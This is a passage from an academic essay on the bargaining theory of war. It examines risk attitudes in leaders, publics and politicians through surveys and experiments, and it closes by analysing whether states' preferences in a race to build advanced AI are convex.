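Like lotteries, the side payments and linked issues that Fearon proposes for indivisible stakes can restore a bargaining range between risk-acceptant states, provided that they add something for which the states' utility is not convex.

Suppose that A and B each have utility x² over a share x of a territory but are risk-neutral about money. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would bear a cost of 0.2 from fighting. If A takes the whole territory and pays B, B accepts any payment of at least 0.3, and A is willing to pay up to 0.7. The bargaining range is 0.4 wide, as it would be if they were risk-neutral about the territory.

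A single payment is no easier to enforce than a draw, because B could take the money and then fight for the territory anyway. Instalments avoid this problem. If A pays B every year, and each payment is worth at least 0.3 of a year's possession of the whole territory, B would be worse off going to war. A would also be worse off if it stopped paying, because B would then attack.

States can also exchange whole stakes. Suppose two islands are equally valuable, and each state's utility from each island is x², where x is its share of that island. Splitting both islands equally gives each state a quarter of its maximum utility, but taking one island each gives them half. War for both islands would be worth 0.3 of the maximum, so both states prefer the exchange to war and neither has a reason to break it. The exchange fails if a state's utility is convex over the two islands together, because one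 island is then worth only a quarter as much as two, which is less than the state expects from war.

Linking the territory to an issue on which both states have concave utility can work if that issue is important enough. Suppose that the states also share some trade, which they currently divide equally, and that war over the territory would not affect it. Each state's utility from trade is the square root of its share, multiplied by a weight that shows how much trade matters compared with the territory:

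- If the weight is 1, half of the trade is worth 0.71 to each state, and the option of fighting for the territory adds 0.3. Each therefore needs a deal worth 1.01. If A takes the territory, B would get only 1 even with all of the trade, so this exchange fails, and dividing the territory does not help.
- If the weight is 2, each needs 1.71. A can take the territory and give B between 73 and 87 percent of the trade, and both will accept.

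Because utility from trade is concave, each additional share of trade in this exchange is worth less to B and is a greater loss to A. Trade is more useful for keeping the peace if war would end it. With a weight of 1, war would then be worth only 0.3, while an even split of both the territory and the trade would be worth 0.96 to each state, so neither would want to fight.

These deals can fail for other reasons. Urpelainen notes that linking issues makes negotiations more complicated and costly, which can make arbitration cheaper. If a leader mainly wants to stay in office, as in Goemans and Fey's model, money or trade will help only if it wins the leader support at home.

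### Taking turns and repeated draws

The earlier derivation shows that a single draw settling the whole dispute cannot enforce itself. If the stake yields something every year, such as the income from a fishing ground, states can draw lots for each year's yield, and the loser can still win future draws.

Suppose that each state has utility x² over its share of each year's income, and that war would give the winner all future income. War is again worth 0.3 of the value of having everything forever. An even split every year is worth only 0.25, so both states would rather fight than accept it. With an annual coin toss for the whole income, the loser gets nothing this year but expects an average of 0.5 in every later year. It therefore accepts the result if it values next year at least 60 percent as much as this one. Taking the whole income in alternate years is easier to sustain, because a state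 will wait its year if it values next year at least 43 percent as much as this one.

Possession may also make a state stronger. If the state that holds the fishing ground has more than a 70 percent chance of winning a war, it will refuse to hand it over, however patient it is. The shift in power that Powell describes is then an obstacle to taking turns.

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested repeated coin tosses that no one enforced. Pairs of players competed for 100 francs, worth one dollar, in each of 30 rounds. A coin toss gave the money to one of them, but either could reject the result and start a contest in which both spent money to improve their chances of winning. The contest was worth 25 francs on average to each player, so a player who cared only about money should have rejected every toss they lost. Repetition should not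 have changed this, because both players knew which round would be the last.

Losers accepted the result 58 percent of the time when the toss was free and compulsory, and 78 percent of the time when both players had chosen to pay five francs for it. However, few pairs chose to pay, and pairs offered the paid toss avoided a contest in only 20 percent of rounds, compared with 54 percent for pairs with the compulsory toss. The players seem to have relied on each other to accept losses in turn. This is some evidence that people will honour a non-binding draw, but a player who did so gave up at most the chance to fight for a dollar in that round.

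The Mafia families whose contract lotteries Fearon cites also had a repeated stake, since a family that lost one contract could hope to win the next and would put future contracts at risk by starting a war. Criminal groups can also have an authority that enforces their agreements. *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson 2022) uses declassified FBI reports to argue that the American Mafia had a surprisingly formal court system that kept its members' disputes from becoming violent. These courts do not explain how the lotteries worked, because Fearon's evidence concerns the Sicilian Mafia.

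## Evidence on the risk attitudes of leaders, governments and publics

Researchers cannot observe a government's utility curve directly, so they have asked voters to judge hypothetical settlements, inferred risk attitudes from alliances, offered politicians a choice of gambles, and paid students to play war games. The results bear on Fearon's doubt that many leaders have been risk-acceptant, but each method measures something slightly different.

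### Presidential approval in an Arctic dispute

Gottfried and Trager studied how a leader's popularity changes with each additional share of a disputed territory. Historical records are a poor guide to this because leaders choose which crises to enter and may start only the wars that voters are likely to forgive. They therefore ran a survey experiment on 2,500 American adults in June and July 2012.

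Respondents read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich area in the Arctic, to which neither had a clear claim. Two features of the story varied at random:

- **Russian rhetoric.** The Russian leader either called for negotiations with international participation or threatened to enforce Russia's rights "on the battlefield".
- **The outcome.** Eleven versions ended in a peaceful agreement that gave the United States between 0 and 100 percent of the territory, in steps of 10. Two ended in a war that killed about 1,500 troops on each side and gave one country everything.

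This made 26 combinations, and each respondent read one. Opposition politicians criticised the president in every version, so that differences in what politicians said would not affect approval. Respondents then rated how the president had handled the situation.

Approval was 29 percent when the United States peacefully received none of the territory and 80 percent when it received half. Respondents hardly distinguished between getting nothing and getting a tenth, and most of the increase, 29 points, came between shares of 40 and 50 percent. Approval of a 40 percent share was about 51 percent, but it would have been about 70 percent if approval had risen in a straight line. Approval was below that line at every share between nothing and a half, as it would be with convex utility. Gottfried and Trager drew 100,000 random resamples of their data, and none produced a concave curve.

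A president who cared only about approval would therefore gamble when offered less than an even split. An 80 percent chance of half the territory and a 20 percent chance of nothing gives an average of 40 percent of the territory. The expected approval from this gamble is about 70 points, against 51 for a sure 40 percent. In the x^r form, with half of the territory as the whole prize, this corresponds to an r of about 3.8, which is strongly risk-acceptant.

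Above an even split, approval fell to 66 percent. This contradicts another of Fearon's assumptions, that leaders always want a larger share. Democrats' approval fell from 91 percent at an even split to an average of 73 percent above it, while Republicans' fell only from about 70 to 66, a drop that could be due to chance. Gottfried and Trager attribute the peak to ideas of fairness, because most people think each side should get half of a resource that neither has earned.

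Respondents disliked war, even when the United States won:

| Presidential approval | Moderate Russian rhetoric | Aggressive Russian rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful settlement with less than half | 38% | 32% |
| Won war | 28% | 46% |
| Lost war | 24% | 18% |

Aggressive rhetoric raised approval after a won war by 18 points and lowered approval of concessions by about 7. Gottfried and Trager suggest that a concession made under threat looks imposed, and people judge imposed outcomes as less fair. With moderate rhetoric, every peaceful settlement was more popular than the expected result of fighting, whatever the odds of victory. With aggressive rhetoric, the comparison depended on what the settlement offered:

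| US share in the settlement | Chance of victory at which war becomes more popular |
|---|---|
| 40 percent or more | none |
| 30 percent | above 81 percent |
| 20 percent | at least 40 percent |
| Less than 20 percent | almost any |

Gottfried and Trager conclude that in such contexts there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war, but the figures for this dispute suggest that there would be one. The president would accept 40 percent of the territory even if victory were certain. If the Russian leader faced a similar public, the smallest shares the two leaders would accept could never total more than 80 percent, so an even split would satisfy both. Approval is strongly convex below half, but a leader needs no more than half of the territory to reach maximum approval, and war is so unpopular that even victory earns less approval than a fair compromise.

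War would be more likely if the two publics had different ideas of a fair division. Gottfried and Trager deliberately made both countries' claims ambiguous, and note that historical or cultural claims might make a different division seem fair. If each public thought its own country deserved two-thirds, and approval rose steeply just below that point, no division could bring both leaders close to their highest approval.

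### What approval reveals about leaders

Gottfried and Trager treat approval as a proxy for the preferences of leaders who want to maximise it. This is reasonable for elected leaders, since approval is closely related to their chance of winning elections. The convex approval curve does not show that either the public or the president enjoys risk, because respondents judged finished outcomes rather than gambles. The curve is convex because many respondents withheld approval until their country got a fair share. Similarly, the leaders in Goemans and Fey's model become risk-acceptant only because of the threshold for staying in office.

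The proxy also assumes that each additional point of approval is worth the same to a president. Suppose a president needs the approval of only half the public to be safe. A 40 percent share of the territory, which brings 51 percent approval, would then be almost as good as an even split. The curve would still be convex at the bottom, but the steep part would come at a smaller share of the territory, and a settlement would be easier to reach. A president who needed 75 percent approval would care much more about the difference between a 40 and a 50 percent share.

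Leaders can also hide concessions from the public. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy was willing to remove American missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, but the Americans warned the Soviets that they would cancel the deal if anyone mentioned it in public. Gottfried and Trager cite this as evidence that leaders worry about appearing to give in to threats. It also shows that a leader may accept terms in private that would be too politically damaging in public, so an approval curve can overstate what a leader must be offered to settle.

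### Risk attitudes inferred from alliances

Surveys cannot reach the governments of the nineteenth century, so scholars have looked for signs of risk attitude in what those governments did. Bueno de Mesquita, whose spacing of outcomes O'Neill criticised, built an indicator from their alliances in the 1980s:

1. Estimate how much every other state could expect to gain by challenging a given state, based on their capabilities and on how similar their alliances are. The total, V, measures the state's vulnerability.
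2. Find the alliances that would have made the state as safe as possible and those that would have made it as vulnerable as possible. Call the resulting totals Vmin and Vmax.
3. Calculate (2V − Vmax − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin), which is −1 for a state that is as safe as it could be and 1 for one that is as exposed as it could be.

If a state's vulnerability is 30 and could have been anywhere from 10 to 60, its score is −0.2, or slightly risk-averse. The reasoning is that a state accepts risk when it passes up safer alliances. Penn State's *Collaborative Research on the Expected Utility Theory of War* describes EUGene, a publicly available program that generates risk attitude scores for all states from 1816 onwards.

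Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, used these scores to study countries involved in Europe between 1816 and 1992. They found that democracy was associated with risk aversion regardless of the strategic situation, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than states with stable governments. The components of democracy had different effects, so the result does not point to a single cause, such as elections.

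Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) studied disputes among the great powers and argued that uncertainty about the international system deters cautious leaders from starting disputes but does not deter risk-acceptant ones. Their results supported the argument that risk attitude and uncertainty have to be considered together. Tarar makes a similar theoretical point, that a willingness to take risks matters most when a state does not know how its opponent will respond.

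However, exposed alliances are weak evidence of a taste for gambles. A state can be exposed because nobody wants to be its ally, or because it values independence more than safety. O'Neill's complaint about leaders who choose the uncertain course also applies to alliances, since a risk-neutral government would accept exposure if it expected enough in return. Fearon's doubt concerns the character of leaders, but the score does not change when a new leader keeps the old alliances. Weitsman and Shambaugh's result could also partly reflect the many European democracies that joined the same large alliance after 1949, which would give them safe scores whatever their governments thought about risk.

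Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *War and Reason* uses these scores in a larger theory that predicts when disputes between states turn into wars. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Bennett and Stam compared this theory with the other major explanations of war and reported that other variables outperformed it. This does not show which part failed, but it gives little reason to trust the theory's measure of risk attitude.

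### Experiments on elected politicians

Experimenters can ask living politicians to choose between gambles. Most of these experiments test prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, so people tend to take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. Losses also matter more than equal gains (loss aversion), and people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

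The standard test is the "Asian disease" problem, in which people choose between two programs to fight an epidemic. In the version that Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave to members of parliament, 400 people will die under program A. Under program B, there is a 33 percent chance that nobody will die and a 66 percent chance that 600 people will. Other participants read the same choice in terms of lives saved. About 400 people die on average under either program, so a risk-neutral person would have no preference between them.

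Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the problem to about 155 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to representative samples of 1,557 citizens. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the percentages who chose the gamble:

| | Members of parliament | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as lives saved | 41% | 36% |
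| Outcomes as lives lost | 80% | 71% |
| Both versions together | 63% | 54% |

The wording had about the same effect on politicians as on citizens. The politicians gambled more often in both versions, but this difference is less certain because the overall 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at 53 to 71 percent for the politicians and 51 to 57 percent for the citizens.

In a second experiment, 382 members of parliament decided whether to spend another $100 million on a loan program that had returned less than officials had projected, a choice that resembles deciding whether to continue a losing war. The members voted to continue 84 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for citizens. But they were no more likely to continue when the program was $200 million short than when it was $50 million short (81 versus 86 percent). Officials also projected that the extra money would pay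 for itself, so a risk-neutral politician who believed them would have voted to continue too.

Surveys also suggest that politics attracts people who are comfortable with risk. For *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (2013), Heß, von Scheve and colleagues surveyed the Bundestag in late 2011. Its members described themselves as far more willing to take risks than average people, and significantly more so than the self-employed. People who dislike uncertainty have good reason to avoid a job that depends on the next election. However, a general willingness to take risks is different from convex utility over territory, and someone willing to risk their own career may still be cautious about a war.

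Other experiments suggest that politicians are closer to risk-neutral than other people. The working-paper version of *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports that politicians were less risk-averse than students for gains and less risk-loving for losses. In the published article, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) emphasise that expertise does not remove the effect of wording. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found a similar pattern among Dutch members of parliament, who made some of their choices for real rewards. The members departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

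Like Sheffer and colleagues' study, these studies found that politicians are less cautious than other people about gains, but the results differ on losses, which matter more for war. Politicians gambled more often than citizens to avoid losses in Sheffer's study, but less often than students in the study by Fatas and colleagues. The difference may come partly from the comparison groups, since students are younger and better educated than citizens in general. Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* reviews a meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer that found little difference between elites and the public in how they respond to experiments. The differences in their attitudes were mostly due to elites being older, better educated and more often male.

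Linde and Vis also tested whether politicians use votes or policy as their reference point when the two conflict, and found that votes mattered more. A settlement that improves a country's position could therefore look like a loss to a leader whose support is falling. This fits Goemans and Fey's account of leaders who gamble to stay in office, including the German elite in 1917, although the stakes in the experiment were much smaller.

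### A war game with real payments

Laboratory war games, unlike hypothetical questions about an epidemic, can show whether people will pay to gamble. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) turned Fearon's problem of shifting power into a game for students in Nanjing. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a fight gets all 20 tokens, and both players pay a cost. In the baseline version, fighting costs 5 tokens, and the declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second.

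In the experiment, fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so a risk-neutral declining player should always fight. Declining players fought in the first stage 56.6 percent of the time. This fell to 44.3 percent when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage, and to 28.9 percent when the players could chat before each round, although chatting changed neither the odds nor the costs.

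The experimenters also varied the cost of fighting and the size of the power shift. The cases in which the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage are the most useful for judging risk attitudes, because the declining player then had a choice between a fairly secure 10 tokens and a gamble:

| Version | Average value of fighting | Fought, all offers | Fought when offered 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
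| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Smaller power shift (70 percent chance of winning) | 9 | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Baseline | 11 | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | 71.8% | 65.2% |

A risk-neutral player would accept the 10 tokens in the first two versions and fight in the last two. In the version where war cost least, players whose power was declining still turned down the gamble about a third of the time, giving up 5 tokens on average. Abbink and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one explanation. Another is that 10 out of 20 tokens is an equal split, which many people regard as fair.

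Some choices look risk-acceptant. Players gave up a secure 10 tokens for a gamble worth 9 a quarter of the time, but did so less than 8 percent of the time when the gamble was worth only 7. A desire to punish the other player or a mistake could also explain these choices, and Abbink and colleagues did not use a separate test of risk attitude, such as the one in Dickinson's bargaining experiment. Even if all the choices were risk-acceptant, the figures suggest that few people will give up much to gamble. The stakes were also small, at one yuan for every five tokens.

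### Prospect theory in the bargaining model

Under prospect theory, a side's willingness to accept risk depends on what it sees as a loss. *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca, 2025) applies this to the players in Fearon's model. In the simplest version, each side feels entitled to the whole stake, so every compromise is a loss for both. Maresca's example is the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, in which some on each side claim all the territory of the former British Mandate.

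If A gets a share x, it falls short of its reference point by 1 − x, and its value for this outcome is −λ(1 − x)^β. The exponent β is at most 1, and a lower β means that further losses matter less, so the player is more willing to gamble. The number λ is 1 or more and measures loss aversion. The players also replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p):

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

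When δ is 1, w(p) is simply p, and a lower δ means more distortion. The bargaining range then follows in three steps:

1. If A loses a war, it loses the whole stake, which has a value of −λ. War is therefore worth −λw(1 − p) − cA to A.
2. A prefers a settlement if its value is at least as high. The largest share that A will give up is therefore [w(1 − p) + cA/λ]^(1/β). For B, it is [w(p) + cB/λ]^(1/β).
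3. The two sides can settle if the largest shares they will give up add up to at least the whole stake.

The table applies this to a war with even odds that costs each side 0.1:

| Player | Most that each side will give up | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (β, λ and δ all 1) | 60% | yes |
| Loss-averse only (λ = 2) | 55% | yes |
| Less sensitive to further losses only (β = 0.7) | 48% | no |
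| Distorted probabilities only (δ = 0.5) | 45% | no |
| Mild version of all three (β = 0.83, λ = 1.5, δ = 0.85) | 49.5% | no |

Loss aversion alone narrows the bargaining range but never closes it, because it reduces the weight of war's costs relative to the stake, but not to zero. Maresca proves that when each side feels entitled to everything, the range disappears at low enough costs if either of the other two parameters, β or δ, is even slightly below 1. With the mild version in the last row, the range is empty when A's chance of winning is between about a third and two-thirds. Evenly matched opponents have the most trouble settling, as they do with ordinary convex utility.

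The bargaining range also depends on each side's reference point. In Maresca's full model, each side's minimum acceptable share moves towards its reference point as the biases become more extreme. If the two reference points add up to more than the whole stake, strong enough biases eliminate the range. If both sides have an even split as their reference point and the odds are even, they can settle however strong the biases are, provided that gains and losses have the same exponent. War would then offer an equal chance of a gain and a loss of the same size, the loss would weigh at least as much as the gain, and both sides would also bear the cost of fighting.

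Compatible reference points do not always guarantee a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that A starts with nothing and regards any share as a gain, while B regards 90 percent as its due. Suppose also that A is risk-neutral, B has β = 0.55 and λ = 3, each side is equally likely to win, and war costs each side 0.05. A then wants at least 45 percent of the stake, but B will give up only about 36 percent. B would rather gamble on war than accept the 55 percent or less that A would leave it.

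Maresca suggests that changing the reference points may do more to prevent such wars than revealing private information or making commitments more credible. This is too pessimistic about commitments. Powell's argument about costless lotteries also applies to Maresca's players, so a credible way of enforcing a lottery's result would prevent the war without changing what either side feels entitled to.

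### Whether prospect theory is a rationalist explanation

Parts of Maresca's model are ordinary risk acceptance in different notation. If the players do not distort probabilities and their reference points never move, A's value for a share x can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − x)^β, which is convex and runs from 0 to 1. A player with β = 0.5, for example, values half the stake at 0.29. Such a player is as rational as Fearon's compulsive gambler. Maresca acknowledges that assuming risk-seeking players would give similar results in the simple model.

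Two players who weight probabilities with δ = 0.5 and face even odds both treat the chance of losing as about 35 percent, even if they know it is 50. They behave like two optimists, but better information would not help because they already agree on the odds. Fearon's rationalist leaders weigh risks correctly, so this would be a case of bounded rationality.

Moving reference points also conflict with expected utility theory. In the Asian disease problem, 80 percent of politicians chose the gamble under one wording and 41 percent under the other, although the options were the same and each had 400 expected deaths. No fixed utility function over the number of deaths, convex or concave, can explain this difference. If governments behave the same way, asking whether a government has convex preferences over territory makes little sense without also asking what it currently regards as its own.

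Movsisyan (2021) argues in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining* that a theory of this kind can still be rationalist. In it, a state that expects to lose power through a bargain becomes risk-acceptant and more patient, while one that expects to gain does not. Theorists can therefore predict the change from the state's position. This works well if both sides agree on the status quo. In a long conflict, however, each side may take its status quo from a different date, and the theorist has to know which date each side uses.

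That leaves the person applying the theory a good deal of freedom. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, criticise political scientists for concentrating on the idea that people gamble when facing losses, leaving out other parts of the theory, and fitting explanations to events afterwards. This selectivity matters for war because the way people distort probabilities can reverse the usual pattern of gambling to avoid losses. A state with a small chance of a disastrous defeat may overweight that chance and become cautious, even if it is facing a loss. O'Neill's problem of units is also worse for prospect theory, which needs a scale for both gains and losses.

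### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The evidence best supports risk acceptance over part of the range of outcomes. American voters gave presidents a reason to gamble below an even split but not above it, and politicians gambled mostly when the outcomes looked like losses. Both results are closer to Goemans and Fey's leaders, who are risk-acceptant only when they expect a bad outcome, than to Fearon's compulsive gambler, who would keep betting after a win. A rare leader such as Hitler might still fit Fearon's description, but experiments on ordinary politicians could hardly detect one.

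The results for democracies conflict. Weitsman and Shambaugh associate democracy with risk aversion, whereas Gottfried and Trager find that a democratic public can make its leader risk-acceptant. Both could be right if democracies choose safe alliances in peacetime but their leaders take more risks once an opponent threatens them and demands most of the stake. In that case, giving each government a single risk score for a whole year would be misleading.

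It is also unclear how strong these preferences are. The gamble in the Asian disease problem is no worse on average than the safe option, so even slight convexity is enough to choose it. But war is costly, and two states with even odds and costs of 0.1 can settle unless r is above about 1.32 for both. Only the Nanjing game made players pay to gamble, and their willingness fell quickly as the price rose. Only Gottfried and Trager's respondents judged both a war and the settlements that could replace it. Their preferences were strongly convex, but they disliked war enough to leave room for a deal.

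## Whether states' preferences over advanced AI are convex

The experiments on risk attitudes concern land, loans, epidemics and small sums of money. Researchers have not put comparable choices about advanced AI to governments, so claims about what governments want from it rest mainly on guesses about what it will do. Most of these guesses concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual tasks as well as the best people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than anyone. The first state to build such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the possibility of such an advantage could be enough to set off an intense arms race between the United States and China.

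Roughly speaking, a state has convex preferences over advanced AI if it values half of what AI offers less than half as much as all of it. Whether this is true depends on what the state would get half of.

### What the states would divide

Two states can divide a territory by drawing a line on a map. Advanced AI offers at least four different things to divide, and a government's utility could curve differently for each:

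| What the states divide | Can they measure and split it? | Why utility might be convex | Why utility might be concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, by counting chips | A small shortfall may decide who finishes first | Extra chips add less once a state has enough |
| Lead in capability | Only roughly | A lead may matter little until it is decisive | Staying level already prevents domination |
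| Economic gains | Yes, much like money | The best system may capture whole markets | Further wealth matters less to a rich state |
| Control over the future | Only by sharing power | Some leaders want to rule alone | Survival and independence come first |

A lead in capability is hard to measure because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A lead is also purely relative, whereas economic gains can grow for both sides at once.

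Governments want chips for the wealth and power they bring. A government might be risk-neutral about power but believe that 30 percent of the world's chips would give it only a 10 percent chance of dominating its rival. It would then look risk-acceptant over chips, which is O'Neill's problem of units again.

### How a decisive lead bends the curve

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states trying to build superintelligence. If both follow the same policy, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead over its rival, Δ, and on the technological uncertainty, σ:

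chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A negative Δ means that the state is behind. For the two levels of uncertainty that they plot, the formula gives these chances:

| Lead over the rival | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |

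A state's chance of winning is a convex function of its lead when it is behind and a concave one when it is ahead, like the curve for Goemans and Fey's leaders. Suppose that uncertainty is low and a state trails by 0.1. It can try a risky research program that is equally likely to leave it 0.3 behind or 0.1 ahead. Its average position stays the same, but its chance of winning rises from 27 to 39 percent. A gamble of the same size would lower the chance of a state that leads by 0.1 from 73 to 61 percent. When uncertainty is higher, the trailing state gains only about 2 percentage points from the gamble.

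In this model, a state's utility is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Without the risk of catastrophe, the state's expected utility is 1 − W + W × (chance of winning). A smaller W flattens the whole utility curve but does not change its shape, so a state that could gamble without giving anything up would take the same gambles. It would give up less to take them, however, because it has less to win.

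Roussel and colleagues choose these payoffs directly and do not discuss risk attitude. Their model has only two safe outcomes, winning and losing, so it doesn't need to specify how much states value a share of the prize. The curve bends because of the technology rather than states' preferences.

This kind of convexity does not remove the bargaining range by itself. One state gains whatever chance of winning the other gives up, so the utility frontier is a straight line. Two states that agree on the odds could divide the chips so that each has about the same chance of dominating as it would have of winning a war, and both would avoid the costs of war. The range can disappear only if the states have to settle for something other than a chance of winning, such as a lasting balance in which neither dominates.

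### What a balance of power is worth

Suppose a government's utility is 1 if it dominates its rival, 0 if its rival dominates, and v if neither ever does. If a contest for dominance has even odds and lowers the government's utility by 0.1 whoever wins, the government prefers a lasting balance when v is greater than 0.4.

Two governments can assign different values to v for the same technology. One that mainly wants to be safe might put it at 0.9, since a balance already gives it nearly everything it wants. One that wants to remake the world might put it at 0.2, and would then fight or race for anything better than a 30 percent chance of dominance. A decisive strategic advantage makes preferences over capability convex near the top only for the second kind of government, because it wants to rule others and half the capability is worth far less to it than half the value of doing so.

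The realist tradition in international relations mostly describes the first kind. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), defensive realists think that states act above all to survive, so being at an adversary's mercy is a worst case, as is human extinction. This suggests that v is close to 1, because dominance adds little to the survival of a state that is already safe. That is an inference, since *The Manhattan Trap* ranks outcomes and does not discuss attitudes to risk. It also concludes that such a state would build superintelligence despite the danger if it expected whoever built it to gain a decisive military advantage. A strongly risk-averse state can therefore join a race when it does not believe that a balance is available.

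Fear of subjugation makes a state value a secure balance highly and second place very little. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that either the United States or China might fear economic, technological and military subjugation if it thought the other was close to superintelligence. Imagine a government that values dominance at 1, the worst outcome at 0 and a secure balance at 0.9. It values acknowledged second place at only 0.1, because it would have to rely on its rival's good will. It would reject second place for a 15 percent chance of dominance if the attempt itself lowered its utility by less than 0.05, but it would choose a secure balance over an 80 percent chance of dominance. Its utility is convex over bad outcomes and concave over good ones, so whether it gambles depends on which deal it can get.

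Rendall and colleagues think that China or the United States might risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked war in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this most likely if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A government would not need a taste for risk to do this, because its alternative would be near-certain subjugation.

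An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that advanced AI is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first. Guaranteed defeat therefore looks worse to both than probable catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model in which the winner takes nearly everything.

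Neither argument needs risk-acceptant states. Suppose a government will certainly lose if it stays out of the race. If it joins, it faces a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and, if it avoids catastrophe, a 50 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 1 and defeat is as bad as catastrophe, with both worth 0, then racing is worth 0.25 and staying out is worth 0, so any government would race.

But the premise that defeat is as bad as catastrophe is doubtful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses it for simplicity but calls it unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If catastrophe is worth 0, victory 1 and conquest 0.4, joining the same race is worth 0.35 and staying out is worth 0.4. The government does better by staying out whenever conquest is worth more than a third of victory.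 The same correction can make racing more tempting for a state that would otherwise respect an agreement, because losing the race is then less bad. It matters most when the chance of catastrophe is low.

### Gambling because of position

A government may take more risks once it falls behind, even if it has no taste for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending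 after each further round.

Fernández Domingos and Han also measured each player's attitude to risk with a standard choice among gambles. It did not predict Unsafe choices, though they had expected it to. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the risk could reach 90 percent as when it could reach only 60. The course of the race mattered more. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead.

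These last findings come from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han added after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead is weak. It was barely statistically significant in a model that included the player's first choice, and not significant without it. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that people in a race can behave recklessly for reasons that a test of their risk attitude does not detect.

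Domestic politics could have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single actor, but they acknowledge that an American governing party may sacrifice the country's long-term interests to win the next presidential election. If voters regarded a Chinese lead as a national defeat, a president might resemble Goemans and Fey's leaders, who gamble to stay in office. This is a conjecture. Gottfried and Trager's respondents did punish presidents who accepted less than half, but the dispute was over a piece of the Arctic rather than AI.

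The remedy depends on why a government gambles. A president who races to save their career might stop if voters would forgive second place. If a government gambles because the technology is winner-take-all, anything that made the lead less decisive would help, such as a way for the loser to catch up. Neither change would do much to deter a ruler who simply prefers an all-or-nothing bet on the world's future.

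### Wealth that adds less and less

The argument against convexity is strongest for economic gains. The research organisation Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is unusual among writings on AI rivalry because it argues openly from risk attitude. It assumes that the United States and China are both risk-averse about their future resources, and gives an example:

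- Each side now controls 10 units of resources.
- Without a deal, one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units. The other will fall to 1 unit.
- Each side has an even chance of being the winner.

Forethought uses the logarithm of resources as the utility function, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. A gamble with equal chances of 10,000 units and 1 unit yields about 5,000 on average, but these states value it only as much as a guaranteed 100, the square root of 10,000 × 1. A deal that guaranteed each side 5,000 units would be far better for both. This even split has a utility of 0.92 on the bargaining model's 0-to-1 scale, so both sides prefer it to the gamble unless one of them has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

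Such a state would race despite its risk aversion if the only alternative were to stay at its present 10 units, because the gamble is worth 100 units to it.

The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the losing side kept only a hundredth of a unit, the gamble would be worth 10 units, no more than each side has today. Forethought assumed the logarithm rather than measuring what either government wants.

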